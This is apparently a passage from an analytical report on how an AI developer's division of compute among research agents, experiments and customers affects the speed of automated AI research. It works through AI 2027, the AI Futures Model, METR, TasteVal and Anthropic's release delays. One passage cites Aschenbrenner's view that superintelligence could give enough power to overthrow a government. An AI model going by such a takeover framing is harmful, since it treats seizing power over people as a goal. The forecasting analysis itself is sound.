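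The assumption that taste keeps multiplying beyond the human range is hard to test. On the original numbers, an AI nine standard deviations above the median researcher would choose experiments about 50 times as well, and nobody has observed a researcher that good. The model sets an upper limit on taste, but that limit is also a guess.

### What changed in 2026

The AI Futures Project revised the model in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026). Of the parameters in the equations above, the update describes changes only to those for taste. Lifland raised the value for the top human researchers' taste from 3.7 to 4, and the slope that determines how quickly AI taste improves from 2.1 to 2.3. His colleague Brendan Halstead uses 4.35 and 2.69, while Kokotajlo uses 4 and 3.

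These changes draw on a forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research. In its preliminary results, Anthropic's Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste on tasks with checkable answers. If that holds for open-ended research, AI taste is improving sooner than in the original model. However, choosing experiments whose value becomes clear only months later may be much harder.

The update also changed how discoveries take effect. In the original equations, a better algorithm made the company's AI more capable immediately. The revised model simulates the training run needed to use the algorithm, and this delay makes very fast takeoffs less likely. Aschenbrenner had noted the same delay. He suggested that a company could shorten a large run from months to days by giving up a tenfold gain in efficiency, or do only a few large runs during the intelligence explosion and make a bigger leap with each.

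In the revised model's median case, coding is about 32 times as fast when AI can replace a company's whole coding staff. If that speedup applies in full, research would be about three times as fast under the settings used in the table. Kokotajlo and Lifland had given a multiplier of 5 for their similar milestone, the superhuman coder. The AI Futures Project says that lower expectations for speedups before full automation explain much of the difference between its new forecasts and those in *AI 2027*.

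METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) tests whether so much detail is necessary. It uses 8 parameters instead of the AI Futures Model's 33 and doesn't rely on complete automation of coding or superhuman taste. Most of its simulations still produce 300 to 3,000 times as much research output by 2035. Continued growth in compute and gradual automation could therefore be enough to increase research output enormously, though over about a decade instead of the one year that *AI 2027* describes.

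## How much research speed depends on the share

In the last quarter of 2027, OpenBrain runs agents on 6% of its chips, experiments on 35% and customer service on 13%. Dean doesn't calculate how other percentages would change the speed of its research, but his table and the equations of the AI Futures Model are enough for a rough estimate. The example below combines the two, and its results appear in neither source.

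### A worked example

We assume that AI does all of OpenBrain's coding, so twice as many agent chips supply twice as much coding labour. We also assume that research taste stays the same, and that coding labour and experiments start with equal weights in the formula for experiment throughput.

The effect of each input depends on its elasticity, the percentage by which research speeds up when the input grows by 1%. In the AI Futures Model, coding labour has an exponent of 0.5 and experiment compute has one of 0.65. Multiplying each exponent by a weight of one half gives elasticities of 0.25 for agents and 0.325 for experiments. For moderate changes, then:

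Research speed ∝ (agent compute)^0.25 × (experiment compute)^0.325

If OpenBrain doubles its agents from 6% of the fleet to 12% by using chips that served customers, research goes 2^0.25, or 1.19, times as fast. If the chips come from experiments instead, research goes only 1.12 times as fast, because shrinking experiments from 35% of the fleet to 29% slows it by about 6%. If OpenBrain stops serving customers and gives agents all 13% of the fleet that served them, it has just over three times as many agents as it had at 6%, and research goes 1.33 times as fast.

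At that speed, a year's progress takes nine months, which is a small gain for giving up every customer. Buying chips speeds up research more, since OpenBrain's fleet grows from 7 million to 15 million H100e between the first and last quarters of 2027, and that growth alone would make research 1.55 times as fast if the percentage of compute given to each use stayed constant.

Equal weights are only an assumption, so here is the same calculation with others:

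| Weight on coding labour | Agents 6% to 12%, from serving | Agents 6% to 12%, from experiments | All serving chips to agents | All serving chips to experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.07x | 0.97x | 1.12x | 1.18x |
| 37% | 1.14x | 1.05x | 1.24x | 1.14x |
| 50% | 1.19x | 1.12x | 1.33x | 1.11x |
| 80% | 1.32x | 1.29x | 1.59x | 1.04x |

The 37% row uses coding labour's weight at the start of the AI Futures Model's calculation, assuming that unlimited coding labour could make research 20 times as fast. With a weight of 20%, doubling the agents by taking chips from experiments slows research, and a company that stopped serving customers would do better to give the freed chips to experiments. If OpenBrain always gives the freed chips to whichever of agents or experiments speeds up research more, ending service to customers speeds up research by 18% to 59%.

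The gains are smaller while people still write some of the code. If human coders supplied half the coding labour, doubling the agents would raise the total by only 50%, and with equal weights research would go 1.11 times as fast instead of 1.19. The example covers a single moment, but faster research produces better agents, which speed up research again, so an early gain can grow.

### The best split between agents and experiments

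Moving chips from experiments to agents helps as long as the agents gain more than the experiments lose. Suppose agents have A percent of the fleet and experiments have E percent. One more percentage point makes the agents' compute larger by a fraction 1/A, which speeds up research by a fraction 0.25/A. One more point for experiments speeds it up by 0.325/E. At the best split the two are equal, so:

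A / E = 0.25 / 0.325

OpenBrain uses 41% of its compute for agents and experiments combined. The best split is about 18% for agents and 23% for experiments. Research would then go 1.15 times as fast as with 6% and 35%, without taking any compute from customers.

That makes the customers' chips look less valuable. If OpenBrain moved all 13 points from serving to research and divided the resulting 54 points in the best way, its research would go 1.35 times as fast. But it could get a factor of 1.15 just by rearranging the chips it already used for research, so the customers' chips would add only a further factor of 1.17.

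The same rule can run backwards, from a company's budget to its beliefs. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show that a company that minimises its costs spends on each input in proportion to that input's elasticity. Even if a company doesn't optimise perfectly, its budget still reflects what it thinks each input is worth. For Dean's split to be the best one, the weight w on coding labour would have to satisfy:

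0.5w / 0.65(1 − w) = 6 / 35

The solution is about 18%, so Dean's table makes sense if experiments matter more than four times as much as coding labour at that point in the story.

That belief isn't unreasonable. METR's simpler model assumes labour accounts for 12% to 35% of the combined returns to labour and compute. If agents supply the labour, the best share for them would be 5 to 14 of OpenBrain's 41 points. Dean's 6 is within that range, while the 18 from equal weights is above it.

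The AI Futures Model also partly supports Dean, because its weights change as the inputs grow. In the settings above, coding labour starts with a weight of 37%. If labour grows 10,000-fold while experiment compute stays the same, its weight falls to 22% and the best split is about 7 to 34, almost the same as Dean's. But in Dean's table experiment compute has also grown 525-fold since 2024. When both increases are included, labour's weight is about 35% and the best split is 12 to 29. Dean's reason for capping the agents, that labour would be abundant and experiments scarce, therefore holds up, though his cap may be only about half as high as it should be.

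Getting the split wrong by that much slows research only slightly. With a weight of 35%, OpenBrain's research would go only 4% faster with a 12 to 29 split than with a 6 to 35 split. Even with equal weights, research reaches at least 95% of its best speed if agents get between 10 and 26 points. This is probably the best defence of a forecast that guesses the split.

### Why the AI Futures Model keeps its percentages fixed

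The AI Futures Model does not calculate the best split of compute at every moment. Its developers considered adding this but left it out, partly because they had limited time and expected other improvements to change the results more. They also found it hard to define what a company should be optimising. For example, if the goal is to have the most capable model at the end of the year, the best plan is to spend all the compute on experiments until a particular day, then switch all of it to training, but real companies don't work to a single deadline like that. Continuous optimisation might also make the equations harder to solve.

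One of the developers suggested a simpler check, which is to plot how many extra experiment chips a company in the model would need to make up for losing one agent chip. If a company divides its chips well, that number is always one. The developer suspected that this doesn't hold in the model.

At OpenBrain's split of 6 to 35, one agent chip is worth about 4.5 experiment chips if agents and experiments have equal weights, and one experiment chip if agents have a weight of 18%. A plot of this kind would be an easy way to check whether a simulated company's fixed percentages are slowing its research, though by the calculation above, even a bad exchange rate may correspond to a small loss of speed.

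The two older simulations, Davidson's takeoff model and GATE, also treat compute for experiments and compute for automated work as separate inputs. According to the AI Futures Project, research in both models depends on these two inputs and on the fraction of tasks that AI can do. Unlike the AI Futures Model, GATE also links customers to the total stock of compute. According to Epoch AI, investment in GATE builds the stock of compute for training and running AI, that stock determines how much work AI can automate, and the resulting economic growth leads to more investment.

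This matters for the worked example because customers help to pay for new chips. Suppose OpenBrain gave all its serving chips to agents and could then buy no more hardware. Its research would immediately become 1.33 times as fast and stay at that speed. If it instead kept its customers and its fleet continued to grow, its research would pass that speed in about six months.

### Can more thinking replace experiments?

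All these results depend on how well extra labour can make up for scarce experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. At zero, two inputs are useless without each other, like left and right shoes. Above 1, a company can make progress without limit by increasing only one. The AI Futures Model's median setting corresponds to about 0.87, slightly below that threshold.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to use the past behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to estimate how easily labour and compute can replace each other. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, so companies should have moved to using far more compute per employee if substitution is easy, and the ratio should have changed little if it isn't.

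Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour in two ways and got contradictory answers. When they counted raw research compute, the elasticity was 2.58, which would make compute and labour good substitutes. When they counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, it was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean no substitution at all. The answers differ because frontier models grew so quickly that experiments at the frontier became more expensive, even compared with wages, while a unit of computation became cheaper.

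The data can't show which version is right. They cover only 27 combinations of company and year, and they include no direct figures for research compute. Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. As they acknowledge, this amounts to assuming that the number of frontier experiments never changed. That is a serious problem, because the estimate is meant to show what happens when the number changes. The assumption also fits poorly with an estimate by You (2025), cited by Cunningham and colleagues, that final training runs used only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024.

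Whether the elasticity of substitution is 0.87 or 2.58 hardly affects what OpenBrain would gain by changing its percentages. With equal weights, tripling the agents by moving all the serving chips to them makes research 1.33 times as fast at the lower value and 1.37 times as fast at the higher one. The elasticity matters far more to how far an intelligence explosion could go, since a million times as much coding labour speeds research up 13-fold at the lower value and 330-fold at the higher one. It would also matter to the gain from tripling the agents if the true value were close to zero, because more agents would then add nothing while experiments were scarce.

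If research speed depends on the number of frontier-sized experiments, OpenBrain's shift toward experiments in Dean's table is sensible. OpenBrain has 0.1 experiment chips per training chip in 2024 and 1.75 at the end of 2027, so its capacity for experiments grows more than 17-fold relative to its training compute.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) consider the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed. They conclude from Whitfill and Wu's estimates that AI couldn't set off an intelligence explosion through better software alone if experiments have to grow in proportion to frontier training runs. But, like Aschenbrenner, they note that small experiments can already predict some results at large scale, and think more research could improve those predictions. They want more data to settle the question.

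An experiment would be more convincing than further historical data. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the earlier estimates inconclusive and suggest that AI companies give research teams random amounts of labour and compute. That would be expensive, so companies could instead vary the amount of AI labour, or ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

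### What more reasoning achieved in TasteVal

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), P-Zero Research's evaluation of research taste, includes a small experiment of roughly this kind. In the evaluation, 20 models and 24 human experts worked on eight open-ended research problems, such as choosing the best training data from a large pool of web text. The model or person being tested designed the experiments and interpreted the results, and a separate AI always wrote the code. Each attempt could use one H100 for 40 hours. A model that needed half as much chip time as the best human expert to reach the same score had a "compute multiplier" of 2.

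To see whether thinking could replace experiments, Jaffe and Sherburn ran Opus 5.0 at three levels of reasoning effort. They also built a version that had to keep thinking between experiments until it had generated 200,000 tokens or the running experiment had finished. The compute multiplier rose at each step. The version that had to keep thinking cut chip time by a factor of 1.38 compared with ordinary Opus 5.0 at its highest setting, but raised the total cost of a run by 53%. It searched the literature more widely, often predicted results and listed conditions for stopping an experiment early.

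The direction of this result favours forecasts that rely on AI labour, but its size is very uncertain. The comparison used only six of the tasks, and the 95% interval for the factor of 1.38 runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may not have helped at all.

It is also unclear whether the extra thinking was worth the money. At the paper's price of $2.50 an hour, 40 hours on an H100 cost $100. An average run with the best model, Opus 5.5, cost $282, so about $180 went to the AI agents that designed, coded and checked the experiments. Adding 38% more chip time would have cost only $38, plus whatever the agents spent using it. But extra hours on the same chip would also delay the results, and a company in a hurry might pay for more thinking to avoid that delay.

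The TasteVal runs spent about $1.80 on AI labour for every dollar of experiments, while Dean's table of OpenBrain's budget has only 17 cents' worth of agent chips per dollar of experiment chips. The comparison exaggerates the difference, since Jaffe and Sherburn paid customers' prices for tokens and ran unusually small experiments. In an early test, they also cut the cost of the model designing the experiments by about a factor of five just by reusing stored text more efficiently. Still, the difference is a reason to doubt that 6 to 35 is a natural ratio for every kind of research.

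TasteVal's main result is that Opus 5.5 had a compute multiplier of 2.3 and that the multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. If taste at the frontier improved that quickly, five to six weeks of improvement in its agents' taste would give OpenBrain as much extra speed as giving all its serving chips to agents.

That comparison probably overstates the models' research taste. The tasks had clear scores and quick feedback, and the models didn't have to decide which problems were worth working on. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop wasn't statistically significant.

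### What the sensitivity analyses vary

A sensitivity analysis changes a model's inputs and measures how much the results change. Most published ones rank technical parameters but don't vary how compute is divided.

In the AI Futures Project's own analysis, which its developers describe as basic, the date of the automated coder depends most on how quickly AI's time horizon is growing, whether that growth accelerates, and what time horizon full automation of coding requires. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI can complete half the time. METR notes that changing the input for acceleration, which determines whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, can move the date from 2028 to 2049.

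The time from automated coder to superintelligence depends most on how quickly AI's taste improves as effective compute grows. Two other influential inputs concern compute: how much research would slow down with a tenth of the experiment chips, and how fast it could go with unlimited coding labour. These inputs help determine the exponent and weights in the worked example, so they affect how much a given share speeds up research. However, the developers' guesses about them are not estimates of the share itself.

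Jaffe and Sherburn show how much taste matters in this model. In Kokotajlo's August 2026 settings, taste doubles with about every 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many benchmarks. The recent trend on TasteVal is a doubling every 4.6 points. When they ran the model 10,000 times with that number, the probability of a taste-only singularity rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date of superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that frontier research behaves like their small tasks.

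Epoch AI's website offers 10,000 simulations of Davidson's takeoff model with varied settings, along with what it calls a superficial analysis of each parameter's importance. A more aggressive set of simulations changes only the assumed amount of compute that would have been needed to automate all work with 2022 methods. With Davidson's original settings, the model predicted AGI in 2040, but the AI Futures Project reports that updating it with newer data, which show faster growth in compute and algorithms, gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

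METR varied each parameter of its simpler model while drawing the others at random, and recorded the median year in which AI could do 99% of AI research and development. That year depended most on how quickly new ideas become harder to find and how much more capable AI has to become to automate more of the work. The weight on labour relative to compute made little difference, because both grow quickly in the model and progress is fast whichever one counts for more.

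METR's model can't capture the effect of a company giving its AI agents more compute. It assumes that AI is so much faster than people at any task it can do that only the remaining human tasks hold up the work, so extra agents wouldn't speed it up. This assumption may be reasonable when AI does half the work, but it becomes less so as AI approaches the 99% that the model is meant to forecast.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the most systematic ranking. It models whether AI progress could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. This requires both the range of research tasks AI can do and the amount of work it does per unit of compute to increase fast enough. Tadepalli drew random values for six uncertain inputs 200,000 times, and both conditions held in 49% of the draws.

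He then calculated how much of the uncertainty about an explosion would disappear if someone learned the true value of each input:

| Input | Share of the uncertainty it would remove |
|---|---|
| How fast AI becomes more efficient at a fixed task | 45% |
| How fast research effort has grown | 11% |
| How research work is spread over short and long tasks | 2% |
| How easily one research task can replace another | 2% |
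| How much time-horizon growth comes from software | 1% |
| How fast time horizons grow | 0% |

The percentages don't add up to 100 because some of the uncertainty comes from combinations of inputs. The input in the fourth row accounts for little of the uncertainty, even though it has a wide range, from 0 to 0.83, with GATE's value of 0.61 as the baseline. The AI Futures Model's setting for coding tasks is equivalent to 0.33, so neglected tasks are a more serious bottleneck in that model than in GATE.

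Tadepalli's model includes only the compute that runs AI researchers. He leaves experiments, and the choice between uses of compute, to future work. His conditions for an explosion also don't depend on the number of chips. Doubling a company's agents would speed up its research, but the chance that its progress would keep accelerating would still be 49%. In Whitfill and Wu's model, devoting a smaller share of inference to research has the same effect as making each AI researcher more expensive to run. In both models, the share can change when an explosion happens, but not whether progress eventually becomes self-sustaining.

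### Models that change the share

Cunningham and colleagues calculate a condition for self-sustaining progress that does depend on the split between agents and experiments. They estimate that progress becomes self-sustaining if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research output by more than about 15%, and that each point has so far raised it by about 9%. In their model, this increase equals the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers multiplied by γ, which is how much AI labour improves with each point. They put γ between 0.15 and 0.3.

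Even with the highest value of γ, running AI researchers would therefore have to account for more than half of research spending. At OpenBrain's split of 6 to 35, running them takes only 15% of the combined total, and a point on the index would raise research output by less than 5%. By this calculation, better coding labour alone wouldn't make OpenBrain's progress self-sustaining.

Jaffe and Sherburn add the effect of taste, which makes experiments more productive too. On TasteVal's trend, each point makes experiments worth about 15% more. With this effect included, if AI does all the research, progress becomes self-sustaining for almost any split between agents and experiments, provided γ is above about 0.21. With Dean's split, the threshold would be about 0.17. But if a third of research spending still goes to human researchers, progress is self-sustaining only if γ is in the upper half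 of its range and experiments take no more than about 30% of spending.

This is the closest any of these analyses comes to varying the split that Dean had to guess. But it doesn't imply that developers should spend more on agents. Spending is a guide to how much each input matters only if the company chose its budget sensibly. If a developer simply raised its spending on agents to half its budget, the agents wouldn't become more productive, and the calculation would no longer be valid.

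Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures for the share of research spending that goes to running AI, so the positions of real companies on this scale are unknown. They want companies to publish how they divide this spending between people, experiments and AI labour, and Chan and colleagues think governments should consider requiring it.

The economist Li Gan does vary the size of the whole research budget in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). In Gan's baseline, a developer gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers, and the period from an automated coder to an AI that surpasses the top human experts in every field lasts 18 months. Gan took the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and assumed that research speed grows with the square root of research compute.

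Cutting the research share in half, from 50% to 25%, lengthens the period from 18 months to 22.1. Near the baseline, one percentage point is worth about 0.11 months, or three days. Gan's formula also gives results for other shares:

| Research share | Months from automated coder to expert-surpassing AI |
|---|---|
| 10% | 28.2 |
| 25% | 22.1 |
| 50% | 18.0 |
| 63% | 16.7 |
| 95% | 14.6 |

In the last row, the developer has no customers and finishes less than three and a half months early. In the 63% row, the research share is 13 percentage points higher, an increase equal to the share OpenBrain uses to serve customers, and the developer finishes about six weeks early.

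The share has so little effect because the whole fleet doubles every six months in Gan's model. A developer that halves its research share will have as many research chips in six months as it would otherwise have today, so it can't fall more than six months behind. The square root also reduces the effect of a cut at any given moment, but it matters less. With the AI Futures Model's exponent of 0.65 for experiments in place of the square root, halving the share would lengthen an 18-month period to 22.7 months instead of 22.1.

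*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares taking chips for safety research from customers with taking them from capability research. Only taking them from capability research delays new capabilities. The delay is smaller if the developer starts with a large share of its compute in research, because each percentage point is then a smaller fraction of its research compute. For the same reason, a developer that has already moved most of its compute to research would gain little research speed by moving the rest.

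Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. Gan's formula gives a delay of about seven months if the research share is cut from 50% to 15%. The gap isn't surprising, because the two estimates use different starting points and measure different periods. Both imply that a cut of two thirds or more would cause a delay of months rather than years.

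Gan combines training, experiments and agents into a single research share, so his model can't show how to divide compute among them. He also assumes that compute grows at the same rate no matter how many customers the developer keeps, which makes giving up customers look more attractive than it would be for a company that needs their money.

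## When the shift happens and what sets it off

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's compute allocation changes most at the turn of 2027. Serving falls from 28% of its compute in 2026 to 20% in the first quarter of 2027, while experiments rise from 6% to 14%. The superhuman coder arrives in the same quarter. Dean attributes the drop in serving to the growing value of OpenBrain's own work, which also leads the company to delay releasing its best models.

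### The order of events in AI 2027

In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain uses a model called Agent-1 for its research from late 2025, and by early 2026 the model makes algorithmic progress 50% faster. OpenBrain releases Agent-1 to customers only after several competitors have matched its older public model. It releases a version ten times cheaper in late 2026. In January 2027 the next model, Agent-2, triples the speed of algorithmic progress, and in March Agent-3 becomes a superhuman coder.

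AI agents speed up OpenBrain's research for about a year before its compute budget changes much. From 2025 to 2026, the share for serving customers falls by only two percentage points, and the shares for experiments and agents rise by one each.

The jump that follows is partly an effect of how Dean's table divides time. The 2026 column is an average for the whole year, so it best describes the middle of 2026. The next column best describes mid-February 2027, about seven and a half months later, and the remaining columns are three months apart. Experiments gain about one point a month between mid-2026 and mid-February 2027, and more than two points a month for the rest of 2027. Serving loses about one point a month over the same first period, very little in the spring and summer, and 1.7 points a month at the end, when OpenBrain is racing towards superintelligence.

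The superhuman coder can't be the only trigger either. It arrives in the last month of the first quarter of 2027, but customers' average share of compute for that quarter is already much lower than in 2026, so OpenBrain must have started moving compute before then. Agent-2, or the expectation of Agent-3, would have to be enough to start the shift.

Customers still gain about 280,000 H100e during this shift, because the whole fleet grows by 3 million.

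### Aschenbrenner's stages

Situational Awareness has two timetables. In the faster one, AGI arrives in 2027 and superintelligence in 2028. In the slower one, AI takes longer to master the last parts of a researcher's job. Here is the slower timetable beside that of *AI 2027*:

| Research speed | AI 2027 | Situational Awareness, slower timetable |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5x to 2x | 2026 | 2026/27 |
| 3x or more | January 2027 | 2027/28 |
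| 10x or more | Second quarter of 2027 | 2028/29 |

Aschenbrenner doesn't say when a developer would take chips from customers, only that it would want to "reserve some of the GPUs" for experiments and training.

His argument suggests when moving a large share of compute to agents would be worthwhile. In the first stage, AI works almost as an engineer but has blind spots in other areas. In the second, people still hold up the last part of the research, so many of the extra agents would be waiting for them. The developer also has yet to learn how to coordinate a huge organisation of AI researchers. On the slower timetable, a developer would therefore have little reason to give agents half its compute before 2028 or 2029.

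OpenBrain can move compute earlier because most of it goes to experiments, which are useful even while people direct the research.

### What a customer's chip earns

A developer that gives more of its chips to research gives up revenue, and Dean's figures allow a rough estimate of how much. The table divides his projected revenue by the average number of chips that serve customers, and his projected compute costs by the average size of the whole fleet:

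| | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $45B | $140B |
| Compute costs | $40B | $100B |
| Average serving share | 28% | 17% |
| Revenue per serving H100e | $40,000 | $78,000 |
| Cost per H100e | $10,000 | $9,300 |

OpenBrain expects its income to triple while the share of its chips serving customers falls by more than a third. By 2027, a chip that serves customers earns $78,000 a year, about eight times the $9,300 it costs to rent one. A company in this position should rent every chip it can before it moves any from paying customers to research.

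The harder choice is how to use the new chips. If serving customers had kept its 28% share of compute through 2027, customers would have had 1.2 million more H100e on average. Each would have brought in $78,000, for a total of more than $90 billion, almost as much as the whole compute bill.

That is an upper limit, and the cost could be far smaller. If chips are so scarce that OpenBrain turns away customers who would pay the usual price, each chip it gives to research costs it revenue from those customers. If it has already served everyone who would pay that price, another chip might earn very little. A developer can also take chips from its free users first, since they bring in little revenue. Dean doesn't say which situation OpenBrain is in, and withholding the best models makes it harder to tell, because no one can observe what customers would have paid for them.

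The timing helps OpenBrain afford the shift. In Dean's projections, revenue first exceeds compute costs in 2026, by $5 billion, and the surplus grows to $40 billion in 2027. The story uses the same compute costs for 2026, $40 billion, but gives revenue of only $35 billion. On those numbers, OpenBrain's revenue falls $5 billion short of its compute costs in the year before the shift, and it depends on investors for longer.

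By the earlier calculation, giving all the customers' chips to research in late 2027 would make OpenBrain's research 18% to 59% faster. A year's work would then take between seven and a half and ten months, saving roughly two to four and a half months a year. OpenBrain's competitors are three to nine months behind. Giving up every customer could therefore double a narrow lead, or let a company in second place catch up, but it would extend a nine-month lead by a much smaller proportion.

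Whether that is worth more than a year's revenue depends on what a company expects from being first. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would probably provide a decisive military advantage, and perhaps enough power to overthrow the US government. A developer that believed this might consider $140 billion a small amount to give up, while one that expected its rivals to catch up a few months later, with little lasting harm to its business, would probably keep serving its customers.

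Better AI makes chips more valuable both for research and for serving customers. An agent that can do a research engineer's work can also do much of the work at other companies, which is why Dean expects OpenBrain's revenue to grow. The developer will prefer research only if the value of faster progress rises more quickly than what customers will pay.

Today's research also affects future customers, who will use the models it produces. Gan accounts for this when comparing two sources of compute for safety research, customer service and capability research. Taking chips from capability research delays the end of the takeoff period. If reaching that point improves customers' services enough, customers lose less overall when the chips are taken from them now. The same reasoning could persuade a developer to limit service for a year in order to offer better service afterwards.

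### What a delay does to the share

Dean expects the leading company's compute to grow 3.4-fold a year. If the superhuman coder arrived a year later than in the story, 6% of the fleet would contain as many chips as 20% would have contained on the original date. The table gives the equivalents for other delays:

| Delay | Growth of the fleet | Share of the original fleet that equals 6% of the later one |
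|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.4x | 8% |
| 6 months | 1.8x | 11% |
| 12 months | 3.4x | 20% |
| 24 months | 11.6x | 69% |

A delay of about seven months has the same effect on the number of agent chips as doubling the share. A threefold difference in the share may therefore change the forecast number of agents no more than a one-year difference in the date of the milestone, with the share held fixed.

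The later date affects research speed even more than the table implies, because experiment compute also grows. In the worked example with equal weights, 3.4 times as many agents would make research 1.36 times as fast. If experiment compute also grew 3.4-fold, research would be twice as fast. An intelligence explosion that starts later would probably move faster at first, even if the developer divides its chips the same way.

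If the milestone arrived five months earlier than it does in AI 2027, OpenBrain would have a smaller fleet and would need to give agents 10% of it to have as many agent chips as 6% provides in the story.

The conversion from 6% to 20% probably won't hold for delays far beyond 2027. Dean expects growth in chip production to slow after that from a factor of 1.65 a year to about 1.25, as production lines for the chips themselves become the limit. If chip design keeps improving at the rate he usually assumes, the world's compute would then grow about 1.7-fold a year. The leading company also can't keep increasing its share of the world's chips by half every year once it has a fifth of them. If its share stayed constant, 6% of its fleet after a further year's delay would equal only about 10% of the earlier fleet.

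### How the authors' dates have moved

The AI Futures Project's dates moved several years later after *AI 2027*, and by November 2026 they had come most of the way back.

The AI Futures Model of December 2025 put full automation of coding about three years later than the group's previous model had. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo checked AI 2027's numerical predictions for 2025 and found that progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. If that pace continued, the takeoff that AI 2027 places in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. By July, a preliminary analysis with more data had raised the figure to about 75%.

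That month the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments reach an agreement in 2029 that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group says it was uncertain how much time remained and chose a concrete timeline because a scenario needs one, so the 2030 date is weaker evidence of its views than its forecasts are.

The forecasts in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, from August, show how much the group disagreed. For the automated coder, which is similar to the superhuman coder, they were:

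| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo's median date is eight months after the story's date. If compute grew as Dean expected, 6% of the fleet in November 2027 would provide as much compute as 14% of the fleet in March 2027. Lifland's median date is almost three years after the story's date. By then, 6% of the fleet would contain about half as many chips as OpenBrain's entire fleet in early 2027, even if the fleet grew only 1.7-fold a year after 2027.

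Less than three months later, the group changed its mind. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's settings had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. All of them now expected AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, the year given in Dean's table. They put the chance at 35% to 65% that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

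Such a large revision after one report is a reason for caution. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if Anthropic's true pace was anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and if it was close to 1.3, much of the case for the new dates would disappear. Lifland and colleagues' methods also give different dates. When they kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7-fold speedup, the median date for replacing human researchers was February 2027, while a simple extrapolation from employees' reports of how much AI raises their productivity gave mid-2028. They couldn't establish why their model had been wrong.

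The estimate also fits Aschenbrenner's slower timetable, in which AI speeds up the work by 1.5 to 2 times in 2026/27. The comparison is loose because his figure seems to describe research work, while the estimate describes AI progress as a whole.

All these forecasts assume that companies go as fast as they can, or at least don't deliberately slow down much. Anthropic has recently slowed down deliberately in a few ways.

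### What Anthropic has held back

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that AI companies should slow down during what he calls the most treacherous stretch of AI development. He also announced several decisions about releases, internal use and training.

One of them looks a lot like OpenBrain's delayed releases. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. In both cases, customers have to wait for a model that already exists. But OpenBrain has more reason to wait as its models become more useful for research, whereas Anthropic only has to wait until its filters are good enough. More capable models might need better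 filters, so the pauses could recur, but Anthropic would still want to sell the models.

According to CyberScoop, Amodei said Anthropic also delayed full internal deployment of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. OpenBrain does nothing similar in early 2027, when it wants its best model working on research as soon as possible.

As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research into more capable AI. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei regards this as a small first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Amodei wants a law that requires a wait of 60 to 90 days at first. The commitment doesn't prevent Anthropic from selling a model during the wait, so once the filters are ready,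 customers could get a new model before Anthropic's capabilities researchers do, which would reverse the order in *AI 2027*.

The rule would be hard to apply to Agent-2, because OpenBrain trains it almost continuously and updates it every day. Someone would have to decide which daily update counted as a new model.

Forecasters have used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate what such waits would do if a company kept them up throughout the takeoff. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives median delays to two milestones, and Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, give the delay to superintelligence:

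| Waiting period | AI replaces human researchers | AI does nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | n/a | n/a | 126 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | n/a |

The delays to the later milestones are longer than a single wait because each new model has its own wait. Gould and Bostock explain that the delays aren't even longer because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days hopelessly inadequate and assumes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Anthropic's models lie ahead. If research stopped completely for 14 days at each generation, the total delay would be 12 weeks, more than twice the simulated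 delay.

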